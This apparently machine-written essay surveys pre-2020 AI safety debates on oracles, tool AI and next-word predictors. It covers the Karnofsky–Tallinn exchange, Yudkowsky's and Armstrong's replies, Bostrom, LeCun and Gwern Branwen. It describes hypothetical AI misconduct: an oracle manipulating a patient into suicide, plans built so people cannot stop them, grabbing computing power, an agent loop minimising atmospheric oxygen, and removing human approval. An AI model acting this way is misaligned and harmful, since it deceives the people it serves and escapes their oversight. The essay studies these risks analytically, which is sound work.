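# How AI safety writing before 2020 treated predictive and self-supervised models

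## Predictors, agents and the charge of neglect

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. In the 2000s and 2010s it was a small field. Its main centres were the Singularity Institute in California, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the web forum LessWrong, joined later by companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind. Much of the early writing was about machines far more capable than any that existed. One long-running question was whether such a machine would be safer if it only answered questions or made predictions.

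Language models, which learn by predicting text, later became the main line of AI development. Safety writers could therefore be accused of neglect. The charge is that they believed prediction was harmless, so they spent years on imaginary predictors and overlooked the real ones that engineers were building. Whether the charge is correct depends partly on what training by prediction involves.

### How a language model learns

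A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. In training, a program hides the next token from the model and then checks the model's probabilities against it. Because the correct answers come from the text itself and not from human labels, researchers call this self-supervised learning. Before about 2019, most of them called it "unsupervised".

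The measure of error is the loss. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, the 2018 paper that introduced OpenAI's model GPT, wrote the training objective as a sum over the whole text:

Σ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

Here uᵢ is the token at position i, k is the number of earlier tokens the model can see, and Θ is the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Training increases the sum. The loss is the negative of that sum, averaged over the tokens, so training decreases it. The loss on a token is about 0.01 if the model gave the correct token a probability of 0.99, and about 4.6 if it gave it a probability of 0.01.

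Suppose a text runs "She filled the kettle and soon it began to", the author's next word is "whistle", and only four words are in play. The network first gives each candidate a raw score. A function called softmax then raises e to each score and divides by the total, which yields probabilities. With invented numbers, one round of training looks like this:

| Candidate | Score | Probability | Score after update | Probability after update |
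|---|---|---|---|---|
| boil | 2.00 | 0.644 | 1.36 | 0.353 |
| whistle | 1.00 | 0.237 | 1.76 | 0.531 |
| leak | 0.00 | 0.087 | −0.09 | 0.083 |
| sing | −1.00 | 0.032 | −1.03 | 0.032 |

The loss before the update is −ln 0.237, or 1.44. Differentiating the loss shows that each wrong word's score should fall by that word's probability, and the right word's score should rise by one minus its probability. So the score for "boil" falls by 0.644 and the score for "whistle" rises by 0.763. After the update, the loss is 0.63.

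In a real training run, stochastic gradient descent changes the scores indirectly, by tracing the error back through the network and shifting each parameter a little. GPT's learning rate, which sets the size of the shift, never went above 0.00025, and each update averaged the error over 64 passages of 512 tokens. After training, GPT had a perplexity of 18.4 on its corpus. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, so a value of 18.4 means about as much uncertainty about the next token as a choice among 18 equally likely ones.

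"Boil" was a sensible guess, but the update penalised it anyway because the target is whatever the author wrote, whether or not it was true or wise.

To produce new text, a program draws a word from the model's probabilities, adds it to the passage and repeats. In ordinary next-word training, none of this output goes back into the training data.

### How reinforcement learning differs

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by rewarding the results of its actions. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter on policy optimisation in the company's teaching course Spinning Up, derives the simplest version. A policy is the rule that gives each available action a probability in each situation. The system acts for a whole episode, the program adds up the reward R, and the update moves the parameters in the direction of

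Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · R

averaged over many episodes. Here π is the policy, aₜ is the action at step t, sₜ is the situation at that step, and ∇ marks the direction in which the parameters would have to move to make the action likelier. An episode that ended well makes all its actions likelier.

The formula becomes the next-word update if the "actions" come from a fixed file of human writing and every R is set to 1. But those two changes remove most of what makes RL distinctive.

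One of them concerns the data. OpenAI tells students that a loss function is usually defined on a fixed data distribution that does not depend on the parameters, whereas in this kind of RL the data must come from the most recent policy. For example, a robot that turns left more often collects more data about what is on its left.

The other concerns the score, R, which depends on what happened after the system acted. A refined version of the update, called reward-to-go, credits each action only with the reward that arrives later, so training can strengthen an action that earned no immediate reward because it helped bring about a later one.

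In an RL version of the kettle story, the system itself writes "boil" and continues for a page, and a reader rewards the finished story. A high reward makes "boil" more likely, whatever the original author wrote. If an early sentence made the reader more receptive to the ending, training makes that sentence more likely too. Next-word training on a fixed file can't reward a prediction for its effects in this way, because no prediction changes the next passage or how it will be scored. A pure predictor is a system trained only in this way, with no reward for what its predictions bring about.

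All of this describes the training signal. Most of the serious disagreement about predictors is about one of two questions that this description leaves open: what kind of computation the finished network carries out, and what happens when people read its predictions and act on them.

### Oracles, tools and agents

Older AI safety terms classify systems by what they do and mostly don't specify how they learn. An agent chooses actions for their expected effect on the world. An oracle only answers questions. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) gave the standard definition of an oracle. A tool AI computes and displays options but does not carry them out.

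The term "tool AI" comes from Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who contrasted tools with agents in a 2012 post criticising the Singularity Institute. Both calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given the existing data. An agent then executes that action, while a tool summarises the calculation for a person, including the likely consequences and the next-best options. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores routes and shows the best one but leaves the driver free to ignore it.

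A language model fits this scheme badly. It does not rank actions by how well they maximise anything, so it lacks the step that Karnofsky's tool and agent share. It works as an oracle only when the likely continuation of a question is an answer. The nearest match is the "Predictor" in LessWrong's undated reference entry *Oracle AI*, a system that turns a body of data into a probability distribution over future data. That is close to a description of GPT. The entry also lists two proposed dangers of such systems, which are that they might pursue goals that diverge from human goals and that their predictions might influence people.

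### What there was to study

Before 2020, safety writers had three prominent real predictors to examine. All three used the Transformer, a neural network design from 2017.

- June 2018: OpenAI released GPT, with 117 million parameters. Its makers trained it on about 7,000 unpublished books, then fine-tuned it (trained it further on labelled examples) for each task.
- October 2018: Google released BERT, in sizes of 110 million and 340 million parameters. It learned from books and Wikipedia, about 3.3 billion words in all.
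- February 2019: OpenAI announced GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters and 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages.

In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) hid 15% of the tokens in each passage and trained the model to predict them from the words on both sides. This makes BERT better suited to comprehension tests than to writing, which requires a model to work from left to right.

Access was not much of an obstacle, since from late 2018 a safety researcher with a modest budget could run experiments on a strong language model. OpenAI released GPT's trained model, and Google did the same for BERT. Devlin and colleagues estimated that anyone starting from BERT's trained model could reproduce each of their results in at most an hour on a single Google Cloud processor, or a few hours on a graphics card. OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 at first but released a much smaller version immediately.

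It is harder to say whether the results would have seemed important, because the quality of GPT-2's writing varied. OpenAI's public announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), described text that stayed coherent for a page or more. About half the samples were reasonable on familiar subjects such as Brexit or *The Lord of the Rings*. The model did worse on technical subjects, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

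It could also attempt tasks for which it had no specific training, and these attempts are the best record of its limits. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, tested it on several:

- On questions about a passage it scored 55 out of 100, against 89 for people. That matched or beat three of four baseline systems that had trained on more than 127,000 examples.
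- On factual questions with no passage to consult it got 4.1% exactly right. Systems that looked the answers up managed 30 to 50%. (The questions were hard: Alec Radford, the lead author, got 14 out of 100.)
- Its summaries of news articles barely beat three sentences picked at random.
- Its translations from English into French scored 5 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations. That was slightly worse than swapping each word for its dictionary equivalent.

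The paper described such performance as "still far from use-able" for practical purposes. The way the researchers prompted the model for summaries looks more telling now than its score. They typed "TL;DR:" after the article, as people do on the internet. Without that hint the score fell by 6.4 points, so a model trained only to predict text was responding, if weakly, to something like an instruction.

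### Three claims inside the charge

The charge of neglect bundles together claims that could be true or false separately, and each needs its own evidence.

The claim about belief is that safety writers thought prediction was harmless or non-agentic. Their writings can settle this, and the two 2012 texts already differ. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect deliberate trickery from a tool. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom thought an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but "still remains potentially dangerous". A writer could also think a model non-agentic without thinking it harmless. In 2019 OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2 to produce fake news and spam, which does not require the model to have goals.

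The claim about effort is that safety writers studied language models less than was reasonable at the time. The oracle debates are of little use in judging this. A count of papers and posts would help, together with a standard for how much work was reasonable in such a short period. GPT was released about eighteen months before the end of 2019, and GPT-2 less than eleven months before.

Some writers did complain of neglect before 2020, but not all about the same thing. Karnofsky objected that the Singularity Institute ignored the distinction between tools and agents. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objected that people studying superintelligence had typically assumed a rational agent pursuing its own utility. Only Byrnes (2019) came close to the present charge. In a forum post, *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, he called the safety issues raised by self-supervised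 learning "neglected", though he gave no count to support this.

The causal claim is that safety writers neglected language models because they thought prediction was harmless. Showing that they held this belief and did too little work on language models would not show that one caused the other. They might have passed over GPT-2 because it performed poorly, translating worse than word-by-word substitution from a dictionary. They might also have assumed, as Drexler complained, that dangerous AI would be an agent, and so ignored predictors without holding any view on whether they were harmless. Better evidence would be participants' own accounts of how they chose their projects, or a difference in behaviour between those who thought prediction safe and those who did not.

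The claim about effort is the most vulnerable to hindsight. Readers now know that making next-word predictors bigger worked extremely well, so they can easily read the early papers as announcing it. There were some signs at the time. OpenAI, in its 2018 post on GPT, saw "significant room for improvement" from more computing power and data, and Radford and colleagues found that GPT-2's scores on tasks it had not been trained on rose steadily with model size.

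Other evidence also favored BERT over GPT. A BERT model that Google built at the same size as GPT averaged 79.6 on GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests, compared with GPT's 75.1. Radford and colleagues, who built GPT-2, said it was unclear whether its extra data and size could make up for the inefficiency of reading in only one direction. A researcher could reasonably have concluded in early 2019 that BERT was the more promising approach. Even Byrnes, who was trying to recruit people to work on self-supervised learning, expected that general AI would probably need new, more brain-like designs. He thought it "somewhat less likely, but not impossible" that scaling up the Transformer "to some ridiculous size" would be enough.

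## The arguments over oracles and tool AI, 2008–2014

The texts that best show what safety writers believed about question-answering AI date from 2008 to 2014. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder and main theorist of the Singularity Institute, wrote the earliest of them. He worked on "Friendly AI", his term for a superhumanly capable system whose goals match human values. People new to the problem kept telling him it could be avoided by building an oracle, a system that would only answer questions. They reasoned that an oracle would need no goals, so nobody would have to make it friendly.

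Yudkowsky (2008), in *Dreams of Friendliness*, replied that an oracle needs goals to decide how to think. It has to choose what to learn, how to digest its data and which of all possible replies to give. A random arrangement of computer memory would do none of this, so something must steer the machine towards a very small target. He argued that people overlook this steering because answering a question doesn't feel like pursuing a goal. Someone who glances at a watch and says "7:30" isn't aware of wanting anything, although the answer depends on a brain, a watch and years of practice at using both.

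Giving a machine the goal of answering questions could also go wrong. Yudkowsky imagined a machine that fills the universe with tiny users who ask tiny, easy questions. Sealing the machine in a box would not help much, because it would still talk to people, who are easy to manipulate. Programmers also could not simply order it to affect the world only through its answers. Even a spinning hard drive pulls very slightly on the objects around it, so the machine would break the order whatever it did.

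He thought that making a safe oracle would require most of the work of Friendly AI, though he did not say that an oracle was impossible. In the comments he said that he reconsidered every year or so how much safety an oracle would add, because Nick Bostrom of the Future of Humanity Institute thought the idea might be important.

Those comments came closer to describing language models than the post did. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years later, described a passive system that combines all its input into one huge probability distribution. Users could then look up the probability of one event given another. The system would update and halt, without trying to get more information. Legg called it a "really fancy version of GZIP", after the file-compression program, because a program that predicts data well can also compress it. He thought the danger lay with its users, who might act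 badly on its answers or modify it to collect its own data.

Yudkowsky did not rule this design out, but he was "extremely doubtful of the concept of a passively safe superintelligence, in any form". His reason applied specifically to predictors, which have to model whatever the world contains in order to predict it well. If a user asks what a hostile AI would do, the system's model of that AI may amount to a running hostile AI, and its output goes to a person it might persuade.

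Another commenter expected a "forecasting oracle", which predicts its next input from its past ones, to arrive before a question-answering one, but noted that putting a question to it would not be trivial. This was later true of GPT-2, which researchers prompted to summarize articles by adding "TL;DR:" at the end. The discussion soon moved on to whether rival AIs would keep one another in check.

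### Karnofsky's program

In May 2011 Holden Karnofsky phoned Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype and a major donor to the Singularity Institute, to ask whether the institute's work was useful. *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) contains an edited transcript of the call and more than six weeks of emails. Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, was also on the call and suspected that "friendly" and "unfriendly" would turn out to be the wrong concepts altogether.

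Karnofsky compared prediction with arithmetic. Once people knew how to make a computer calculate, computers overtook them almost overnight, without having to rewrite their own code. He thought prediction might advance in the same way. Someone would work out how to turn data into predictions and run the method on fast hardware, and the resulting machine would be far better than any person at forecasting the results of an action. It could report those forecasts without any power to act on them.

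Tallinn doubted that anyone could cleanly separate such a machine from one that maximises something. So Karnofsky wrote out a program. In simplified notation it runs:

```
goal = understand(request)
for each action in possible_actions:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    score = goal(outcome)
    if score beats best_score:
        best_score = score
        best_action = action
report(best_action)
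```

The opening line turns the user's request into a scoring rule. Karnofsky assumed that this step required only a human-level understanding of what the user wants.

The loop then works through a fixed list of possible actions, and for each one `predict` estimates what would happen if somebody took it. The program has more data than any person could read, but it does not collect any more. Karnofsky thought `predict` was the only part that had to go beyond what people and computers could already do, and he pictured it as the human method of prediction running on better hardware.

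Next, the program applies the user's scoring rule to the predicted outcome and keeps the action if it scores higher than the best one so far. After the program has checked every action on the list, `report` displays the best one. Karnofsky wanted an interface like that of Google Maps. It would break the plan into parts and show the expected results at different times and under different assumptions. A user who disliked the plan could add a constraint and run the program again.

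"Which function(s) would you be concerned about here?" he asked. It was a good question, because no line in the program acquires resources, rewrites code or acts on the world. A machine that compares plans has to estimate their consequences without carrying them out, just as people do.

Tallinn chose the prediction function, and later called it "a rug" that hid all the potential problems. The world contains clever people and unsolved problems, so a function that forecasts it well must be able to do much of what those people do. Karnofsky had not explained how the function would do this, or what the side effects would be. Tallinn proposed that anyone who thought they had a safe oracle should test the idea by asking what it would do with a really hard question, such as a famous open problem in mathematics. It might look for more computing power.

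His other objection applied however the function worked. A few extra lines of code, which he called a "master" program, could turn the oracle into an agent by repeatedly asking the oracle for the best action and then taking that action. He imagined one that asked which data packets to send over the internet in order to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere.

Karnofsky, the best-known defender of tool AI, agreed that such a loop would probably be easy to add. He thought the machine would be "enormously dangerous" even without it, because it would help its users get whatever they wanted. He worried more about a person using it to take over the world than about a runaway program. But he disputed the value of the institute's research. He argued that greedy or malicious users would ignore any theory of friendliness, and that well-intentioned users who accepted checks on their power would be safe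 without one.

They also disagreed about whether the machine would improve itself. Tallinn thought anyone who owned one would ask it for better code, since that was the easiest way to make it more powerful. Karnofsky thought an owner would ask for superweapons or medical advances first. He also doubted that the machine could easily improve on the human method of prediction, which evolution had produced through millions of years of trial and error.

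By the end of their exchange, Tallinn thought Karnofsky's case required too many things to be true together. The first general AI would have to be a tool, its predictions would have to be free of side effects, and nobody could use it to create another kind of AI. Tallinn gave the combination less than a 10% chance, and probably less than 1%. Karnofsky said this was not exactly his position but might be close enough for now.

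### The critique of 2012

A year later Karnofsky made the argument public in his critique of the Singularity Institute. The relevant part appeared on LessWrong as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012).

Karnofsky's case was stronger than the Google Maps comparison suggests. Discussions of oracles usually assumed a machine with goals, which people would have to confine or carefully design to have the right goals. Karnofsky said his tool had no goals. Neither of its two steps, calculating and displaying, is an instruction to maximise anything in the world. The tool might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, but it would have no reason to deceive anyone about the ranking.

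Karnofsky also argued that if programmers can separate the code that scores options from the code that carries them out, they can replace "execute" with "display". Nearly all existing software allowed this. Some routes to advanced AI might not, such as copying a human brain that nobody understood, but programmers could not install a friendly utility function in a copied brain either. He asked which routes would let people design an AI's goals but not switch off its ability to act.

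He answered three common objections. Some people told him that powerful AI would come from a program that improved itself and would therefore be an agent. He said that a tool could go through a set number of rounds of improvement and stop. Others said that a tool would have to gather data, which is already a kind of action. He answered that it could treat its data as fixed and openly recommend what else to collect. Still others expected people to build agents anyway in a race for power. He replied that anyone so reckless would be unlikely to slow down to apply a theory of friendliness.

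Karnofsky complained that the institute had published almost nothing on any of this, and his description of the literature was fair. The institute cited *Thinking inside the box* on the dangers of oracles, but he thought that paper assumed an oracle was an agent in a box. Another paper it relied on, by Steve Omohundro, included goals in its definition of AI.

### What the replies got right

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky (2012) renamed the proposal a "planning Oracle", a system that searches possible plans and reports the best one to a person. He thought the proposal looked simple because it left four parts unexplained: how the machine understands the user's wishes, models the world, searches for a plan and explains the result.

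He began with the search. No program can check every possible action, and even Google Maps does not check every route. Rubik's Cube shows how hard searching can be even when the result of every move is certain. It took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that could solve any position in 20 or fewer. On real problems a machine would settle for a good plan, and which one it found would depend on its shortcuts as well as on the user's goal. To beat human planners it would also have to do original research, as people did with the cube, and not just apply human intuition faster.

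Explaining the machine's answers was no easier. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue could recommend a pawn move, but its reason was a tree of billions of possible continuations. An oracle might produce a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and no human could confirm that the protein would fold as predicted. After taking a dozen answers on faith, users would ask for plans they could understand. The machine would then have to take users' minds into account when choosing its output.

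Yudkowsky illustrated the possible result with an example from a LessWrong commenter, Viliam_Bur. A patient asks the machine for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. It replies that he will soon die and that nothing can prevent it. He despairs and kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the prediction true.

Suppose that the machine scores each possible message by the chance that the disease disappears, minus 0.01 for every $1,000 spent. With invented figures:

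| Message | What the patient does | Chance the disease goes | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An operation would probably cure you | Has the operation | 0.90 | $30,000 | 0.60 |
| Tablets might cure you | Takes the tablets | 0.60 | $1,000 | 0.59 |
| You will die soon, whatever you do | Kills himself | 1.00 | $0 | 1.00 |

The lethal message would easily score highest in a program that scores messages, but Karnofsky's program scores plans. If suicide scored highest, the program would display "kill yourself" and the patient would refuse. The program could trick the patient only if its scores included the report's effect on the person reading it.

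Yudkowsky answered that attempts to make the reports useful would tend to introduce that effect. A machine designed to be accurate can make a grim prediction that comes true because it was announced, and one designed to produce good outcomes can lie to bring them about. He didn't claim that any particular failure was certain. His argument shows that a planning oracle is hard to specify safely, but not that Karnofsky's program, as written, would manipulate anyone.

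Stuart Armstrong, an Oxford researcher and co-author of *Thinking inside the box*, thought most of the difficulty lay in the machine's summary of its plan. Armstrong (2012), in *Tools versus agents*, pointed out that an effective plan for a large goal would be a long series of emails, grants and computer commands whose purpose no reader could work out, rather than an explicit instruction to "kill all humans". The user would therefore depend entirely on the summary. If the machine favoured summaries that people in the future would endorse, it could choose a plan to lobotomise everyone and label it a cure. Having people pick the best summaries from a list would not solve this, because they would not know what the summaries described.

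Armstrong also noticed that a plan achieves nothing if people abandon it halfway. A tool that ranks plans by their results will therefore give higher rankings to plans that nobody wants to stop until it is too late. He judged the tool slightly safer than an unrestricted agent, "but not by much", and thought an oracle was the more sensible option.

A commenter on Armstrong's post pointed out that much of this depends on whether a plan's score takes account of how people respond to seeing it. If it does, the machine is choosing its output for the effects that output will have. Otherwise, the argument that the machine would manipulate people is much weaker, although it becomes harder to say what makes a plan good.

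Yudkowsky also answered the complaint that the institute had ignored tools, an early version of the charge of neglect. He listed prominent people who had thought about AI without proposing tool AI as the obvious solution, including John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and I. J. Good. He said tool AI might be the right idea, but it was not so obvious that failing to discuss it was negligent. He added that most software acts without human approval. Cars adjust their fuel mix automatically, and trading programs can't pause for approval of each order. The essayist Gwern Branwen later developed this economic argument at length.

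### Oracles and tools in *Superintelligence*

The Oxford group was more sympathetic to oracles. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, whom LessWrong credits with the name "Oracle AI", examined ways to control an oracle. They still found considerable difficulties, even with such a narrow design.

Bostrom returned to the subject in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), comparing oracles with "genies", which carry out a command and wait for the next, and "sovereigns", which pursue an open-ended mandate. *Superintelligence 15* (2014), a post for a LessWrong reading group on the book, summarised his view that narrow superhuman oracles, such as calculators, already exist, but that anyone who could build a good general oracle could probably build other kinds of general AI too.

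He saw advantages in oracles, which suit confinement well and need less understanding of human intentions than genies do. Their operators could allow only yes-or-no answers or probabilities, compare the answers of several oracles, or ask for solutions that are hard to find but easy to check. But an oracle could also give its operator a decisive advantage over everyone else, and it offers little protection if the operator uses it foolishly.

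Bostrom was more sceptical of tools. He argued that ordinary software is safe partly because it is not very capable, and that a tool able to solve hard, open-ended problems would need a powerful internal search. That search might find a solution that met the stated criterion in a way nobody intended, or begin to manage its own work in an agent-like way. *Superintelligence 16* (2014), from the same reading group, took him to mean that a strong enough search is "more or less a goal", and asked whether that was true. One participant replied that he could run a general-purpose constraint solver without fear of an agent emerging. That is a reasonable objection to equating a strong search with a goal, though existing solvers are far weaker than the search Bostrom had in mind.

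### The same objections applied to a next-word predictor

Nearly everyone in this debate pictured a planner that people had designed piece by piece. In the 2011 emails, Tallinn understood Karnofsky's proposal as a prediction algorithm that did not involve "unsupervised learning", the older name for self-supervised learning. Karnofsky thought trial and error could produce a superhuman chess program but not a general intelligence, because learning that way would require a perfect simulation of the whole world. He expected people to understand intelligence first and then write it as code.

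A next-word predictor is something like Karnofsky's `predict` function without the rest of the program, so many of the objections miss it:

| Objection | Does it need a search over answers scored by their effects? | Does it apply to a next-word predictor? |
|---|---|---|
| The machine tells the patient whatever will end the disease | Yes | No |
| It proposes plans that nobody will want to stop | Yes | No |
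| It seizes computers to answer a hard question | No, but it needs a goal and a way to act | No |
| People can't check its answers | No | Yes |
| People trust it too much | No | Yes |
| People use it to do harm | No | Yes |
| A short program turns it into an agent | No | Yes, if its answers are good enough |
| Its model of a hostile mind behaves like one | No | Possibly, if it models minds well enough |

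Each "no" in the last column assumes that the trained network does not carry out a search of its own, which the training method alone can't guarantee.

A language model could still tell a patient that he will die soon, because people have written many such sentences, and he might believe it and die as a result. But the model would not have chosen the sentence for its effect on him. A planner that scores its messages gets better at manipulation as it becomes more capable, while a pure predictor trained longer on a fixed dataset gets better at matching that data, including any manipulative writing in it.

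Yudkowsky's 2008 argument that an oracle needs goals still holds in part. Strong optimisation does produce a trained network, which is a very improbable arrangement of numbers, but a separate training program does the optimising, using text that people chose. The model does not select that text or direct its own improvement, so it does not need the goal of getting information or better code.

That leaves the possibility that training produces a network with goals of its own. Yudkowsky came close to raising it when he observed that natural selection optimised humans only for replication, yet they ended up with their own drives. He used the example to show that powerful optimisation is frightening in general, and did not apply it to Legg's predictor.

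The objections about checking and trust apply more strongly to a language model than to a planner. Deep Blue at least had a search tree, even if it was too large to read. A language model produces a likely continuation, true or not, and the user sees no calculation behind it. This also weakens Karnofsky's defence of tools, which relied on people being able to inspect the reasoning.

Misuse carries over directly. OpenAI's worry about fake news from GPT-2 was a small-scale version of what Karnofsky had feared from his own invention.

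These texts offer little evidence that leading safety writers thought prediction was harmless. Yudkowsky, Tallinn, Armstrong and Bostrom all described oracles or tools as dangerous, and Karnofsky feared what people would do with them. Legg came closest to calling prediction harmless when he wrote that a passive predictor "in itself doesn't seem dangerous", but he expected trouble once people were involved. These writers spent most of their effort on dangers specific to systems that plan, and said little about a system that had simply learned from text.

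### Karnofsky's change of mind

Karnofsky later gave up much of his position. He announced the change in September 2016 in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, when he was leading Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation that had made AI risk one of its priorities. He explained his reasons in a longer Open Philanthropy document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*.

The most important one concerned experts. In 2012 Karnofsky had noticed that hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed the Singularity Institute's arguments. He inferred that the experts had a strong counterargument, and his best guess was the distinction between tools and agents. Friends who worked in technical fields often found the distinction intuitive. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he came to think that most AI researchers were simply uninterested in the subject or afraid of looking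 unserious.

Then *Superintelligence* came out and was received much more warmly than Karnofsky had expected. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that giving machines the right values was a real problem. Karnofsky saw no AI researcher respond to the book with anything like the tool argument, which made him doubt that the distinction between tools and agents mattered at all.

The failure of experts on AI risk to mention tools is weak evidence against the distinction. Karnofsky had concluded that no real community of such experts existed. If he was right, he could learn no more from this omission than from their earlier failure to endorse the institute.

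His technical reason was better. He had learned more about deep learning, which trains large neural networks, and reinforcement learning. Both seemed to make it extremely hard to see how a system reached its conclusions, and he had counted on people being able to see this. Reinforcement learning also seemed to make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. He had considered both problems in 2012 but thought them unlikely.

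Karnofsky still saw some potential in tool AI, but he had become less confident that anyone could build it, because the methods that excited researchers in 2016 seemed to lead more easily to agents. He did not say that Yudkowsky had been right about how a tool AI would behave.

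## Why agency was expected to come from reinforcement learning

In 2016, the year Karnofsky announced his change of mind, reinforcement learning had great prestige. DeepMind's program AlphaGo, which learned partly by playing against itself, had just beaten one of the world's best Go players. But Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook, thought other kinds of learning mattered more. At that year's NIPS conference, he compared intelligence to a cake. According to Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019), he said unsupervised learning was the bulk of the cake, supervised learning (from human labels) was the icing, and reinforcement learning was only the cherry.

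A safety researcher who heard this and kept studying reinforcement learning could have had several different reasons. They might have thought that prediction was safe and agents were not, that predictors would lose out to agents whether or not they were safe, or that nobody yet understood unsupervised learning well enough to do useful safety work on it. In 2016 all of these reasons led to the same choice of project. They led to different choices once good predictors existed, because someone who thinks prediction is safe can keep ignoring it, while someone who was only waiting for something to study should start working on it.

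### LeCun's cake

The cake analogy rests on an argument about information. LeCun (2017), in *A Path to AI*, a set of slides that the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with AI risk, put online, compared how much each kind of learning asks a machine to predict:

| Kind of learning | What the machine predicts | Information per sample |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement | A reward that arrives once in a while | A few bits, for some samples |
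| Supervised | A category or a few numbers | 10 to 10,000 bits |
| Unsupervised | Any part of its input from any other part | Millions of bits |

Training a large network takes enough information to set all its parameters. LeCun quoted Geoffrey Hinton's argument that, because the brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses and a life lasts about 10⁹ seconds, learning needs roughly 10⁵ pieces of information a second, which only the senses supply. A person who won or lost a game every minute of their life would get only about 17 million bits from the results. LeCun conceded that the millions of bits in the bottom row were "unreliable".

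Reinforcement learning researchers disputed the top row. DeepMind answered with a picture of a cake covered in cherries to argue that rewards need not be rare. Synced reported that Pieter Abbeel of Berkeley showed the same picture at NIPS in 2017 to introduce a method called Hindsight Experience Replay. When a system fails to reach its goal, the method treats the actual outcome as if it had been the goal, so the system can learn even from failure.

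LeCun advocated an agent with a predictor inside it, not a pure predictor. In his slides, the agent works out the state of the world, and a component called the actor proposes actions. A world simulator predicts what each action would lead to, a critic estimates the cost of that outcome, and the agent takes the action with the lowest predicted cost. This is close to the program Karnofsky wrote out for Tallinn in 2011, except that LeCun's agent executes the chosen action instead of reporting it. LeCun put the safety measures in the objective, not in the simulator. Part of the objective would be a fixed safeguard, which he called instinct, and the rest would learn the values of the machine's human trainers.

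So a safety researcher could accept the whole analogy and still work on rewards and objectives, because the objective would determine how the machine used what it had learned, even though most of that learning would come from prediction.

LeCun was also thinking mostly about video. A system that has to predict the next frame tends to produce a blurry average of all the plausible futures, and he thought generative adversarial networks were the most promising solution. Text largely avoids this problem, because a language model can give each possible next word its own probability. By February 2019, when LeCun replaced "unsupervised" with "self-supervised" on his slide, the method still worked poorly on video, but Synced could point to BERT and GPT as successes. LeCun now predicted that the next AI revolution "will not be supervised or purely reinforced".

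### The case that agents would win

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern Branwen argued that tools would lose to agents however well they learned. The essay also brought the tool debate closer to real machine learning. Branwen's tool was a system limited to supervised or unsupervised learning, with no power to act, whereas Karnofsky's was a hand-built planner. One example was a network that learns from a database of chemicals which ones make useful drugs, and leaves doctors to run the trials. GPT would count as a tool in this sense.

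Branwen has kept revising the essay. A passage on YouTube's recommendations relies on a 2019 talk, and a remark on GPT-3 is even later, but the main arguments don't depend on either.

One argument is economic, and extends Yudkowsky's point about trading programs that can't wait for human approval. Suppose such a program takes five seconds to choose a trade and a person takes five seconds to approve it. Making the program ten times faster cuts the total from 10 seconds to 5.5, and making it a hundred times faster cuts it to 5.05, with the person accounting for 99% of the delay. No improvement to the program can make the pair more than twice as fast, so the owner gains more by removing the person as the program improves.

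People also make mistakes. In "advanced chess", where human players consult chess programs, the humans at first chose most of the moves. Branwen wrote that from about 2007, wins came increasingly from human errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. He added that people rarely want advice, and that a driver who asks Google Maps for a route, for example, would prefer to just arrive.

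He doubted that even Google Maps was a pure tool. Google tests versions of its products on users and keeps the ones that increase use, so the whole system gets feedback on how its output changes people's behaviour. Similarly, a language model trained to keep users talking would no longer be a pure predictor, even if it started as one.

Branwen's other argument, which he considered more important, was that agents would also be more intelligent. A learner does better if it can choose what to learn from, and choosing is a kind of action. Suppose a learner has to find the point between 0 and 1 where the right answer changes from "no" to "yes". If its examples are random, it needs on the order of a thousand of them for an accuracy of a thousandth. If it can choose each example, it can halve the remaining interval each time, and ten examples are enough.

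Branwen found similar choices at every level of machine learning. A network can decide which parts of its input to focus on and how long to spend on a problem. A program can choose the next batch of training data, set the learning rate or design the network. He expected systems that learned to make these choices to outperform those that left them to people.

Branwen's most relevant example was AlphaGo. DeepMind first trained it to predict the next move in a collection of human games, the same kind of training that GPT received on text. Branwen estimated that this brought it to about professional strength. Self-play then made it superhuman, partly by taking it into positions that never appeared in the human games. Programs that had learned only from those games could make serious mistakes when an opponent tried a strategy so foolish that no human in the dataset had played it.

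However, Go suits reinforcement learning unusually well. The rules determine who won, and a program can easily play itself millions of times. Nobody has an equally easy and reliable way to decide which of two essays is better. AlphaGo shows that rewards can make a predictor better than the humans it learned from when results can be scored this easily and reliably, but it is much weaker evidence about tasks where they can't.

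### Is an agent always at least as good?

Branwen condensed his case into what he called a "trivial proof". An agent can do everything a tool can do, since it can simply decline to act and give an answer instead. Write T for the set of things a tool could do and A for the set of things an agent could do. T lies inside A, so

max score over A ≥ max score over T

When acting doesn't help, the agent matches the tool, and when acting does help, it wins.

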